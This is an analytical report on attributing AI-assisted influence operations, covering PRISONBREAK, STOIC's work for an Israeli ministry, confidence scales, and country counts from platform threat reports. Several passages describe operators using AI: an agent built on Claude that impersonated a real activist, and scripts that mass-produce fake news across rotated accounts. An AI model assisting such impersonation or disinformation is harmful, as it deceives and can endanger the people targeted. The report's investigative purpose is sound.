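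The researchers' case for Israeli involvement in PRISONBREAK depends heavily on the events of 23 June 2025, when Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. Human Rights Watch placed the strikes between 11:17 and 12:18 local time. At 11:52 one PRISONBREAK account mentioned an explosion. At 12:05 another posted an AI-generated video of a blast at the prison entrance, a minute before the earliest apparently genuine video the researchers found on X. Several news outlets republished the fake as real. From 12:36 the accounts told people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates. A second, professionally edited video followed within an hour of the last strike.

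Fittarelli and colleagues took this as a sign that the operators had known about the attack in advance. They then used a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the evidence and marks whether each item fits each explanation. Their ten items produced these results:

| Explanation | Fits | Could go either way | Does not fit | Researchers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
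| Israeli government, directly or through a contractor | 10 | 0 | 0 | High likelihood |
| US government | 3 | 6 | 1 | Medium-high likelihood |
| Another government | 3 | 2 | 5 | Low likelihood |

The totals make the case look stronger than it is. Good Persian and skilled use of AI fit all three explanations, so neither helps to choose between them. The researchers list advance knowledge and synchronised timing as separate items, but they inferred the first largely from the second. The fake video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, which might have been long enough for a skilled team to make a short clip from a photo of the gate. The researchers accept that a professional group could conceivably have done this, but they think advance knowledge is more likely, and the edited second video supports that view.

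Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, shared the fake video about an hour after it appeared and never retracted it. He may have known where it came from, or he may have believed it was real, as news editors did.

The rating for the United States is hard to follow. The researchers write that Sa'ar's post, the network's promotion of a pro-Israel account and its working hours are inconsistent with American responsibility, but in their table they mark all three as evidence that could count for or against it. The two governments' ratings, "high" and "medium-high", also can't both mean "more likely than not" unless the governments were working together.

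A more serious gap is that all three explanations involve governments. The researchers did not separately assess whether an Iranian exile group or a private supporter of Israel was responsible, although the operation linked to the People's Mojahedin shows that exiles can run AI-assisted campaigns aimed at Iranians. The researchers should have included these possibilities, even though they are probably weaker than the Israeli explanation because a group with no warning of the strikes would have had to react very quickly.

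The researchers also could not tell whether an Israeli agency or a supervised contractor was responsible. Either would keep office hours, use desktop computers and employ video editors, and a contractor could have learned about the strikes from its client. Login records, payments, a contract or the identity of the email domain's owner might settle the question. The researchers sent X a list of the accounts on 30 September and had received no reply when they published two days later, which gave X little time to investigate.

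The investigators were more cautious about @TelAviv_Tehran, an X account with an openly AI-generated presenter, and had only medium confidence that it coordinated with the network. They could examine 83 accounts that had shared one of its posts. Of these, 70 looked like paid amplifiers, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. That overlap could also occur if two unrelated customers used the same seller. The timing is stronger evidence, since @TelAviv_Tehran posted its own AI-generated video of the prison burning four minutes after the network's fake appeared.

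### Which links are established

The table below applies the chain to the main recent cases. "Shown" means investigators have published substantial evidence for a link or the operator has admitted it. "Stated" means investigators assert the link but have kept important evidence private. "Open" means nobody has publicly established the link.

| Case | Accounts belong together | Operator | Organisation | Client | State direction |
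|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati officials ("Deadshot") | Stated | Unnamed | Open | Officials named as recipients, payer open | Stated, no orders published |
| PRISONBREAK | Shown | Open | Open | Open | Israeli role judged most likely |
| French municipal elections | Shown | Probably in Israel | BlackCore suspected | Open | Open |
| LKM's news sites | Shown | Unnamed | LKM, stated | Open | No evidence found |
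| Malaysian platform | Stated | Unnamed | BBS, stated by Anthropic and denied by BBS | Open | Open |
| Burke Institute promotion | Stated | People in Russia, stated | Open | Open | Open |
| Dark Clark | Stated | People in Russia, stated | Politology suspected | Open | Open |
| Bogus Bylines | Stated | People in Iran, stated | Unidentified commercial firm | Open | Open |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Stated | Staff or people acting for them, partly shown | Three named state institutions, partly shown | Probably the same institutions | Work for state bodies stated, orders from above open |
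| Meliorator | Shown | RT affiliates, stated by government agencies | RT, alleged in search warrants | Open | FSB officer's role alleged |
| IntelEye's election accounts | Shown | AI agents, according to the company | IntelEye, by its own account | None, according to the company | Open |

Investigators can sometimes learn something about a network's sponsor without knowing who carried out the work. In the PRISONBREAK case, the timing suggests that a government was involved but does not identify any employees. In the LKM case, by contrast, Anthropic named a company but could not confirm who had hired it. Headline writers often hide such gaps by naming a country as soon as investigators have located an operator there.

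### What "high confidence" means

Intelligence analysts usually grade their judgements, and many companies have copied the practice. Microsoft uses three levels:

- **High confidence** generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the question allows a solid judgement. The judgement can still be wrong.
- **Moderate confidence** means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher grade.
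- **Low confidence** means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the analyst has serious doubts about the sources.

These grades describe the quality of the evidence, which is different from the probability that a claim is true. An analyst might think a claim is probably right but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on one doubtful source.

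Smith and colleagues blur this difference by matching several confidence scales to numbers from 0 to 100. They put Microsoft's "high confidence" at 60 to 79, although Microsoft's paper gives no numbers, and put "high" in STIX, a common format for sharing information about online threats, at 80 or above. Readers therefore can't turn Anthropic's "high confidence" about Emirati officials into a percentage, especially as its case study doesn't define the phrase.

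Investigators also need to specify which link a confidence grade covers. Anthropic described a China-based operator who used Claude to recruit informants among people with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria and planned to use bots against Uyghur journalists abroad. Anthropic called the operation aligned with the Chinese government, but had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor rather than a state security body.

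In that case, the operator had drafted bids to sell surveillance systems to government offices, which suggests a private supplier. But the operator also looked for targets with relatives in Xinjiang, and Anthropic thought that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. Anthropic could not determine whether the operator was an agency or a contractor, the same question the Citizen Lab faced, even with access to the operator's prompts.

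### Published frameworks and the degrees of state involvement

Much attribution work follows the framework in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, which Pamment and Smith published in 2022 for two European research centres. It sorts evidence into three types. Technical evidence includes website registrations and internet addresses, behavioural evidence covers how accounts act, and contextual evidence covers the content, the political setting and who benefits. The framework also separates evidence that is public, held by a company or classified. Investigators then consider the legal and ethical risks of naming someone. Microsoft adopted a version that leaves out classified sources.

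The framework requires investigators to show what kind of evidence they have, but they can't use it to decide how much is enough. A report could include evidence in every category even if all of it is weak.

Smith and colleagues add a scale of state responsibility that the researcher Jason Healey developed for cyberattacks. It replaces the yes-or-no question at the end of the chain with ten degrees of involvement. These include ignoring an operation, encouraging it, shaping it through informal contacts, coordinating it by providing support, ordering a contractor to act, and using the state's own staff. In one case study, Smith and colleagues had high confidence that Russia's role in a campaign about corruption in Ukraine lay between shaping and coordinating.

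One of the ten degrees covers officials who run an operation without their government's approval. This possibility matters in the Emirati case because a link to officials doesn't by itself show that the government as a whole approved the work.

*State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (Opinio Juris, 2025) distinguishes technical attribution, which concerns the evidence, from the legal rules for holding a state responsible for an act. International law generally makes a state responsible for a private firm's conduct if the firm acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A government that merely welcomed a firm's propaganda would not normally be responsible. The conduct must also break an international rule, which not every deceptive post does.

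Governments then decide whether to say anything in public. Hedling and Ördén (2025), in *Disinformation, Deterrence and the Politics of Attribution*, examine how liberal states use attribution to deter foreign operations, and argue that research modelled on cyber deterrence overlooks the politics involved. A government may name a rival to warn it and stay quiet about an ally, so public attributions partly reflect diplomatic choices.

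### Can outsiders check the companies?

Outsiders can check some of what companies publish. Meta posts threat indicators for other researchers, and Anthropic lists web domains and accounts for several of its cases. These lists can help confirm that accounts belong together, but they rarely help with the later links in an attribution. Those links depend on prompts, login records and payment details that the companies keep private. Smith and colleagues make a similar complaint about social media platforms, and add that the platforms further restricted researchers' access to data in 2024 and 2025.

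Some of this secrecy is reasonable, but it also hides mistakes. Pamment and Smith, quoted in Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken*, argue that anyone with secret or proprietary evidence who wants to appear objective needs capable open-source researchers. That requires sharing information with them. Smith and colleagues recommend better secure access to such data, which could let an outside reviewer test a finding without making a customer's records public.

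An AI company that depends on investors or customers in the Gulf could also investigate Gulf operators less closely, leave a case out of its reports or describe it vaguely. This concern applies to Anthropic, in which Abu Dhabi reportedly holds a stake. The company did not disclose any Gulf shareholdings or customers in its September report. Shareholdings change with each funding round, so readers need to know who holds shares when a report comes out.

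Anthropic accused people in the UAE government, in blunter terms than it used for Iran, which is good evidence that Emirati money doesn't give complete protection from such accusations. But it named Iranian institutions and no Emirati ones. Legal caution, weaker evidence or commercial pressure could each explain that difference, and nothing public shows which did. Readers also can't tell from one published case whether the company left out others.

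Governments and researchers have interests too. The government of Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, helped produce the report by Smith and colleagues on Russian operations. That is a reason to look closely at weak indicators such as the shared internet address, though it doesn't make the report wrong.

Findings from a second investigator are the best protection currently available against a wrong attribution. In the Burke Institute case, Meta started from OpenAI's tip, but Meta's own account and payment data also led to people in Russia. The two findings were not fully independent, because Meta knew what OpenAI suspected before it began investigating. Anthropic's Kenyan case also started with a tip from OpenAI.

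No platform is known to have published a similar check on the fake accounts in the Emirati case.

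## What separates a commercial operation from a state one

A commercial operation is run for money, and a state operation is run or directed by a government. An operation can be both, because a government can hire a firm to run it. Investigators usually find the operator first, if they find anyone, and then have to judge from the operation's behaviour whether a government probably ordered it.

### Signs that investigators can observe

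The table compares the two types on seven points. The last column gives a case that breaks the pattern.

| Sign | Commercial example | State-linked example | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated targets | LKM: readers on six continents | Emirati officials: the Brotherhood, Sudan and critics of the UAE | Malaysian platform: for sale, but aimed mainly at one country |
| Political line | LKM: opposite slants on one story | Iranian institutions: state doctrine throughout | Network in Iran, 2024: several rival Israeli camps |
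| Source of money | Malaysian platform: paid access | Iranian institutions: state bodies' own work | STOIC: a firm reportedly paid by a ministry |
| Same tools used for ordinary marketing | Kenyan marketer: one template for politics and shops | None reported in the Emirati or Iranian cases | Smaat: advertised coffee, but Twitter called its network state-backed |
| Persistence after removal | LKM: no return reported | Doppelganger: back after a month's pause | New Waves: a marketing firm that returned within months |
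| Access to state media or officials | Malaysian platform: sought a regulator's contract | Central African operation: radio and the national broadcaster | MEK: its own television and radio, but no state |
| What counts as success | Malaysian platform: a million views | Emirati officials: testimony at the UN | Dark Clark: credit claimed in reports to a superior |

Unrelated targets are the best evidence of several customers, but a varied list of customers can still include a government.

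A shifting political line is weaker evidence of a commercial operation, because a state that wants to divide another country may support several sides there. Meta's May 2024 report describes a network in Iran that posed as right-wing supporters of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and as young liberal women who posted about anti-government protests. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the right-wing accounts turned against Netanyahu and supported a more extreme politician, Itamar Ben-Gvir. Someone who looked only at the network's politics could have mistaken it for a firm with several Israeli clients. Meta traced it to Iran but did not attribute it to the Iranian state.

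An operation's persistence shows that someone is still willing to pay for it. By 2024, Doppelganger was losing accounts on Meta's platforms every day but kept spending. Meta thought this was to be expected of a wartime campaign run for Russia's presidential administration. A firm with an ordinary client would probably have given up sooner. But the Social Design Agency, which did much of the work, is itself a company and had no reason to stop while it was being paid.

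Access to state media is the sign of a state operation that is hardest to fake. Anthropic banned four users who had Claude write or edit material for Russian state outlets. One was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, whose articles appeared on its Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti. Another worked for a state broadcaster and used Claude to write screen captions and voiceover scripts, at least one of which went on air. A marketing firm can pay a website to publish an article, but it can't normally write the captions on a state television channel. In the Central African Republic, the Russian operator got material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in return for airtime.

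A firm has to show its client results, so it counts views and followers. A government presumably wants something to change, such as a vote or a UN report. But people who work for a government also have to satisfy their superiors, and views are much easier to report than a change of policy.

### STOIC and the Israeli ministry

The Israeli company STOIC was a commercial operator and had most of the signs of one. It also reportedly had a government ministry as a client.

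STOIC, founded in 2017, describes itself as a political marketing and business intelligence firm. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, dozens of Israeli start-ups received messages inviting them to urgent meetings to become "digital soldiers". Members of several ministries attended the first meeting, in Tel Aviv, according to The New York Times. The Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, which deals with Jewish communities abroad, then commissioned a campaign aimed at the United States, allocated about $2 million to it and hired STOIC.

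STOIC's fake accounts posed as American students, concerned citizens and local constituents. They replied to more than a dozen members of Congress, many of them Black Democrats, and urged them to keep funding Israel's military. STOIC used ChatGPT to write many of the posts. The replies often had nothing to do with the original post. When Representative Ritchie Torres wrote about fire safety, one account responded by blaming Hamas for the war.

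The work was careless in other ways. OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) found that several accounts used the same AI-generated face, and that sometimes two of them replied to the same post. A YouTube channel for the Canadian part of the campaign had one video and no views.

DFRLab described some of the accounts on X in February and March 2024. Meta followed up on that research and announced in late May that it had removed 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages, a Group and 32 Instagram accounts. It also banned STOIC and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI published its own findings the next day. Meta and OpenAI both named STOIC but did not name a client.

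On that evidence, STOIC looked like a firm with several customers, since a ministry for Jewish communities abroad has no obvious interest in trade union leaders or Ghanaian voters. OpenAI found one set of accounts that praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation, in Hebrew. Another set began attacking India's governing party, the BJP, and praising the opposition Congress party during the 2024 Indian election. OpenAI disrupted some of the Indian activity within 24 hours of its start. STOIC also seemed to be preparing a campaign in Ghana.

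On 5 June 2024, the New York Times identified the ministry as the client, based on four current and former members of the ministry and documents about the campaign, including a message that mentioned the budget. On the same day, the Israeli watchdog group FakeReporter published technical evidence linking five websites to STOIC, according to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024). The sites shared an internet address, and their code contained STOIC's domain name and a programmer's username that resembled a co-founder's name. This is good evidence that STOIC built the sites, but it does not show that the ministry was the client.

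The ministry denied any involvement and said it had no connection with STOIC. It called the newspaper's claims "baseless", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Diaspora Affairs Ministry behind influence op. to target US lawmakers*. STOIC did not respond to requests for comment. The case for the ministry's role therefore depends on unnamed officials and documents that outsiders can't examine. This evidence is still much better than any published about the clients of BlackCore or LKM.

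If the report is right, the American campaign was both commercial and state-linked. The Histadrut and Indian campaigns may have been purely commercial, even though some accounts appeared in more than one campaign. Each campaign therefore needs its own label, because no single label fits the whole network.

### A marketer, a lone operator and an exile movement

In Kenya, one person used Claude to turn talking points into batches of 50 tweets that would read like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator also worked as "Elkins Marketer" and used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops, with a link in every fifth post. The politics came from the operator, who often arrived with the posts already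 drafted and wanted Claude to make them sound more human.

Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, though it thought the operation was plausibly aligned with the governing coalition. The shop advertisements show that the operator sold promotion, but they don't show who paid for the political tweets. The buyer could have been a ministry, a party or an admirer of Wandayi, and the state would have been a client only if a ministry paid.

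Kenya has an established market for this work. Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* quotes "John", who runs paid campaigns on X for political and commercial clients. He described a network of about 20 people paid 25,000 to 50,000 shillings a day (about $190 to $390) to push pro-government messages into the country's top trends. During large protests, they created rival hashtags to drown out the protesters' hashtags.

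BBC News' *Kenyan authorities paid trolls to threaten Gen Z protesters, Amnesty says* (2025) reported that Amnesty accused the Kenyan authorities of paying a network of trolls to threaten young protesters. The interior minister replied that the government "does not sanction harassment or violence against any citizen", which does not settle whether officials pay for praise. Nothing connects John's network to the person who used Claude. But his account shows that one group can sell the same service to shops and politicians, so evidence of ordinary marketing can't rule out a government client.

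The Bangladeshi operation had no known client. A single operator in Gaibandha District wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Other software turned the text into audio and video, and a second script scheduled the videos on YouTube well in advance. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

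The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. The operator wanted the stories kept simple "so even village people understand" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Some of the stories also suited Indian interests. Anthropic found no proof that the party or any state directed or paid for the work.

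The videos were aimed at people who already supported the Awami League, an odd audience for a political campaign. The operator may have wanted to keep them loyal or angry. Livestreams can also earn money from advertising and viewers' gifts, and people are more likely to watch news that makes their side look good. Anthropic reports nothing about the operator's income, so the operation could have been activism, a business or both.

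The same party was linked to a very different network while it was in government. In May 2024 Meta removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 Pages that praised the Awami League government and attacked the opposition. About 3.4 million accounts followed at least one of the Pages. Meta linked the network to people associated with the party and with a Bangladeshi non-profit, the Center for Research and Information, but did not report a link to a state body. When a party controls the government, outsiders may be unable to tell whether its supporters are working for the party or for the state.

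Meta wrote in the same report that most of the inauthentic activity it had recently found targeting audiences in the European Union was also domestic, and that much of it involved people connected to local campaigns or candidates.

The third case involves the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), the exile movement whose staff and approval committee helped investigators attribute the operation. The operation had almost every feature in the state column of the table, but no state was behind it. It kept to one political line, promoting the movement's leader, Maryam Rajavi, and attacking both the Iranian government and supporters of the former monarchy. It could also use the movement's television, satellite and shortwave radio.

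Its members shared an AI agent called "Viktor", built on Claude. Anthropic found that they had the agent copy the personal Telegram account of a real activist. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, and an operator then told it in Persian that it was now the activist. It held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

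The operators used about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to write psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people by city, age, job, politics and arrest history. This could endanger people, because Iran treats the MEK as a terrorist organisation and someone who thought they were chatting with a friend could end up in the MEK's files. Anthropic does not report what happened to any of them.

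The operation's public side was more like an ordinary persona network. AI-generated presenters looked like average Iranians, and Instagram accounts at first avoided mentioning the movement. Anthropic rated the whole operation Category Two and could not confirm how much genuine engagement the accounts received. That rating does not reflect the private conversations, which are probably the most serious part.

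A consistent political line and access to broadcasters therefore show that a committed organisation is behind an operation, but that organisation could as easily be a movement in exile as a government. The operators' references to a contract suggest that some of them were also doing paid work.

### What a client gains and risks by hiring a firm

A client mainly buys deniability. Governments often mask their role by paying private companies or working through a third country, according to The New York Times. In STOIC's case, OpenAI could read the firm's requests to ChatGPT and Meta could examine its accounts, but their reports traced the operation only to the firm. The ministry's role might still be unknown if officials had not spoken to the newspaper.

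A firm can also start quickly, because it already has software and accounts that it can reuse for each client. STOIC's campaign began within weeks of the start of the war. OpenAI saw accounts switch from posting about Canada to posting about the United States, India or the Histadrut.

Skill is a less certain benefit of hiring a firm. A firm can do things its clients can't, but STOIC did poor work, with duplicated faces and irrelevant replies. Meta reported that real users often responded to STOIC's comments by calling them propaganda. Clients also have trouble checking a firm's record before hiring it, because its past jobs are supposed to be secret.

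Reusing accounts makes exposure more likely because investigators who find one client's campaign can follow the shared accounts to the others, as Meta did when it connected BlackCore's alleged African work to the French elections. Firms also have to find customers. STOIC had advertised on LinkedIn that it could run AI-backed campaigns, and it deleted those posts after OpenAI and Meta exposed it.

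Exposure can hurt the client more than a failed campaign would. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, wrote that trying to influence American politics in this way "causes strategic damage to the State of Israel in wartime". It may do less damage at home. Achiya Schatz, who runs FakeReporter, told NPR in a story republished by Michigan Public that the group's earlier reports on Israeli influence campaigns had made little impact.

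Clients who judge a firm's work by its follower count may also pay for followers that the firm has bought. Meta found that STOIC's network appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. FakeReporter counted more than 40,000 followers across three platforms, but many of them may have been bots. Nobody has reported what figures STOIC gave the ministry.

Finally, a firm has other customers. While STOIC was reportedly working for an Israeli ministry, it was also attacking the party of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, whose government had close relations with Israel's. The ministry's contractor was therefore creating a diplomatic risk, possibly without the ministry's knowledge.

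### Cheap AI and the demand for firms

AI has reduced the number of people an operation needs. One person in Bangladesh ran a production line for false news, and the Emirati operation may also have had a single operator. Anthropic thought the three Iranian propaganda institutions would have needed a fully staffed office to produce their manuals, databases and campaign plans without AI. A ministry that once had to hire an agency for writing and translation can now do much of that work itself.

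But STOIC sold more than writing. It replaced accounts as Meta disabled them, probably by buying from account farms, and routed its connections through North America to hide its location. A language model does not come with accounts. Even IntelEye, which used AI agents, had to buy them, and most didn't work.

The market also seems to be growing more specialised. Meta's August 2026 report describes influence operations that outsource work to freelancers and contractors in other countries, and likens the people it investigates to markets rather than campaigns. The Israeli "Mother-Child" network used AI to automate its comments, which made the firm's service cheaper to provide. The network probably still had several clients, so AI had not removed the need for the service.

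A government that does the work in-house can also lose its deniability. The Iranian officials who used Claude revealed their own employers. If they had hired a firm, its requests might have revealed only the firm, as STOIC's did. A government that runs an open model on its own computers avoids this problem, but it still needs accounts.

AI probably makes firms less necessary for writing and planning, but still useful for their accounts and for putting distance between a client and the work. The evidence is thin because it comes from operations that investigators caught, and nobody has counted how many governments hired firms before and after language models became cheap. Prices would be a better guide, since the daily rates that John described in Kenya should fall if AI is replacing hired accounts as well as hired writers.

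## Which countries have been named as sources, and what the counts miss

By August 2026, Meta had traced the networks it removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour to 81 countries. Russia was the most common source, with 53 networks, ahead of Iran with 41 and China with 14. The networks had targeted at least 135 countries, most often the United States, followed by Ukraine and France.

These totals go back to 2017, when Meta began reporting on such networks, and they include networks aimed at people in the operators' own country. Most of the networks either predate AI-generated personas or did not depend on them, because AI-generated content was, in Meta's words, only an "occasional tactic" until recently. The figure for Russia therefore includes every network Meta has caught from there in nine years, whether or not it used AI.

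### Lists from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and TikTok

Google's figures put the countries in a different order. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) covers the YouTube channels and other accounts that the company removed from April to June, and links them to 23 countries and Hong Kong. Adding up the channels for some of those countries gives these totals:

| Country | Networks removed by Meta since 2017 | YouTube channels removed by Google, April to June 2026 |
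|---|---|---|
| China | 14 | 9,186 |
| Russia | 53 | 2,083 |
| India | Not given | 1,778 |
| Azerbaijan | Not given | 981 |
| United States | Not given | 277 |
| Iran | 41 | 13 |

Nearly all the Chinese channels belonged to one long-running network. The Indian channels all promoted Indian parties or politicians.

The ranking of countries also changes from one quarter to the next. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) reports that from January to March the company removed 3,236 channels linked to Indonesia and 2,018 linked to Russia. All the channels linked to Indonesia supported its government. In the next three months Google linked none to Indonesia, although it removed several groups of channels that praised the Indonesian government in Indonesian. It gave no source country for those groups, or for about half of all the campaigns in the second bulletin. Google also doesn't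 identify which campaigns used AI, so its figures can't show where AI-generated personas come from.

OpenAI and Anthropic can identify the use of AI, but their lists are much shorter. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has four cases of covert influence, one of them about China. In June OpenAI reported on users in China, and in August on the Russians promoting the Burke Institute. Its October cases came from Russia and Iran.

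The nine cases Anthropic published in September 2026 are more varied. Two were Russian and one was Iranian. The others involved Emirati officials, companies in France and Turkey, single operators in Kenya and Bangladesh, and an Iranian exile movement. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical of the misuse it finds. None of the nine is Chinese, although the report's chapter on surveillance covers the Chinese operator who targeted Uyghurs.

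TikTok publishes its removals every month and reported a total of more than 50 operations for 2024 (TikTok, 2025). The Boston Globe (May 2024) reported that most of the operations TikTok had listed by then came from the same country as their audience. Other platforms publish less. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, found the platforms' reporting inconsistent and singled out TikTok for giving details.

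### Source countries for generated personas

The next table covers the main cases from 2025 and 2026 in which operators made personas, or the personas' posts, at least partly with AI. The evidence of AI use is thin for some cases. For example, some profiles in a Chinese network aimed at Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan "likely" had AI-generated photos, according to The Record's *Meta says it disrupted influence operations linked to China, Iran, Romania*.

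| Source country | Named actor | Type | Who made the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | None | Unknown | Meta, reported by The Record |
| China | None | Probably a private company with provincial governments as clients | OpenAI |
| France | LKM Company | Firm | Anthropic |
| India | None | Domestic, sponsor unknown | Meta |
| Iran | Three propaganda institutions | State bodies | Anthropic |
| Iran | None ("Bogus Bylines") | Commercial operator | OpenAI |
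| Iran | None (two networks posing partly or wholly as Americans) | Unknown | Meta |
| Israel | BlackCore, suspected | Firm | Meta, Viginum |
| Israel | IntelEye | Firm, which calls the work research | The New York Times |
| Kenya | "Elkins Marketer" | Marketer | Anthropic |
| Pakistan | Inter-Services Public Relations | Military | Meta |
| Russia | ANO Dialog | State-linked organisation | Meta |
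| Russia | None (Burke Institute) | Unknown | Meta, OpenAI |
| Turkey | BBS, which denies it | Firm | Anthropic |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | Unnamed Ukrainian expatriate | No sponsor identified | Meta |
| United Arab Emirates | Unnamed officials | State-linked, AI-made personas not confirmed | Anthropic |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman | None | No case in these companies' lists | None |
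| No country given | People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran | Exile movement | Anthropic |

The UAE is the only Arab Gulf state linked to a case, and that case is uncertain because Anthropic did not show that AI had made the personas. Meta's two threat reports from 2026 and Google's two bulletins attribute no network to any Arab Gulf state.

Two subjects that matter to Gulf governments appear in Google's first-quarter bulletin. The company removed 10 YouTube channels and blocked 13 web domains that supported the Rapid Support Forces, the Sudanese group that the UAE denies arming, and linked them to Sudan. It also closed seven advertising accounts used in two separate campaigns that criticised Qatar, but named no source country for either campaign. Google credited Meta with a lead on one of them, but none of Meta's reports from December 2025 to August 2026 describes a network attacking Qatar.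 Meta may have covered the network earlier, or may have seen too little of it to report on it.

### Why the counts don't rank countries by activity

Meta counts each network as one, whatever its size. In December 2025, Meta described a Russian network aimed at Moldova that had five Facebook accounts and two Pages with about 146 followers, and had spent $24 on advertising. It also described a network in Africa that had 70 Pages with about 621,400 followers and had spent $107,300.

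The total also depends on how Meta separates one network from another. Meta has linked a series of Iranian networks it had been removing since 2018 to the International Union of Virtual Media, a propaganda group under American sanctions. If Meta counted those removals separately, a single organisation accounts for several of Iran's 41 networks. Russia's total could grow similarly, because the people behind Doppelganger responded to years of removals by starting several smaller campaigns.

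An operator's location can also differ from the client's. In August 2026, Meta listed one network as originating in France and Spain, although it thought the freelancers running it were probably working for Russians. Freelancers also ran the large African network, from countries including Mali, Nigeria and South Africa. Meta thought they were likely working for people in Russia, mostly without knowing it.

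Meta does not explain which country's total includes a network run from one country for a client in another. If it counts by where the operators live, its figure for Russia is too low, and an Israeli firm's work for a foreign client would count as Israeli. Gulf clients could be missing from the lists for the same reason. S2T, the surveillance vendor that Anthropic thought had Gulf customers, is apparently Israeli and Singaporean.

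Companies also find more networks where they look harder. In late 2025, Meta removed an Iranian network whose personas had AI-generated photos and included an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist. The operators quickly returned, and Meta's systems caught some of the new accounts automatically. Meta routinely watches for networks it has removed to come back, so it can catch operators it already knows more easily than ones it has never seen. This may be partly why the countries at the top of its list stay there.

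OpenAI says its work defends against "foreign threat actors" and what it calls "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". That is a reasonable priority, but it probably leads the company to spend more time on China than on friendly governments. Russia, Iran and China may still be the most active sources, since all three appear repeatedly in several companies' lists. That agreement is better evidence than any one company's total, but the companies share tips, so their findings aren't fully independent.

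Government support for this research has shrunk as well. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, links X's removal of Chinese bots that year to the loss of American bodies that tracked foreign influence, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. DiResta has a stake in the argument, having helped run a research project that a State Department official accused of taking part in censorship. Still, fewer investigators will probably find fewer networks, even if operators are just as active.

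Finally, each company sees mainly its own service, so Iran's 13 YouTube channels may mean only that Iranian operators prefer Instagram or X.

### American networks

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls Russia, Iran and China the three leading sources of foreign influence. The United States has run fake accounts too, which is easy to miss from that summary alone.

In August 2022, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Unheard Voice*, a study of accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed that summer. Over about five years, the accounts had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia and criticised Russia, China and Iran. Some posed as independent news outlets, and some personas had AI-generated faces. Twitter gave the United States and Britain as the presumed countries of origin. Meta later linked its part of the network to people associated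 with the US military. A total like Meta's would count this operation as one network, even though it ran for several years in several languages.

In June 2024, Reuters reported that the Pentagon had run a secret campaign during the Covid-19 pandemic to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials. Most were created in the summer of 2020 and posed as Filipinos. The Pentagon later extended the campaign to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it told Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin. A senior defence official confirmed to Reuters that the military had spread propaganda against the vaccine.

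According to Reuters, Facebook had identified some of the U.S. military's fake accounts by the summer of 2020 and complained to the Pentagon. The military asked the company to leave them up, arguing that many served counterterrorism purposes, and some stayed active. If that account is right, Facebook dealt with the fake accounts privately. The public learned about the vaccine campaign from reporters four years later. An American company may find it harder to expose its own country's military than a foreign one, though one episode can't show how often that happens.

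Google has linked more recent campaigns to the United States, involving 571 YouTube channels in the first half of 2026. Some supported the American government or a political party, while others attacked the government. Google does not report that any American state body ran them.

### A pro-Ukrainian network from Ukraine and Bulgaria

Meta traced a network to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria. The network targeted audiences in ten countries, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Latvia. It called for support for Ukraine's military, warned of Russian influence in the European Union and tried to discredit politicians it considered pro-Russian. Meta removed 72 Facebook and 16 Instagram accounts.

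The network used invented journalists and AI-written articles, much like the Russian networks in the same report. One group of accounts posted links directly to its targets' Pages. Only about 500 accounts followed the network on Instagram.

Meta reports no link to the Ukrainian government, but the case shows that people on the Ukrainian side use generated personas, which a list of the top three countries would leave out. Meta says the network originated in both Ukraine and Bulgaria, but doesn't explain whether the network counts once or twice in the totals by country.

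### The Pakistani military's invented journalists

In late 2025, Meta removed a network that used AI more widely than most of the Russian ones. Meta attributed it to Inter-Services Public Relations (ISPR), the media wing of Pakistan's military. The network targeted Pakistanis and promoted national unity and the central government. Many of its personas claimed to be journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province where separatists have long fought the state.

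The operators gave the personas Balochi names and stolen photos of people in regional dress, and had them praise Balochi culture. The network's main brand was "The Balochistan Diaries", a blog with accounts on X and YouTube. One of its supposed journalists was "Abbas Bugti".

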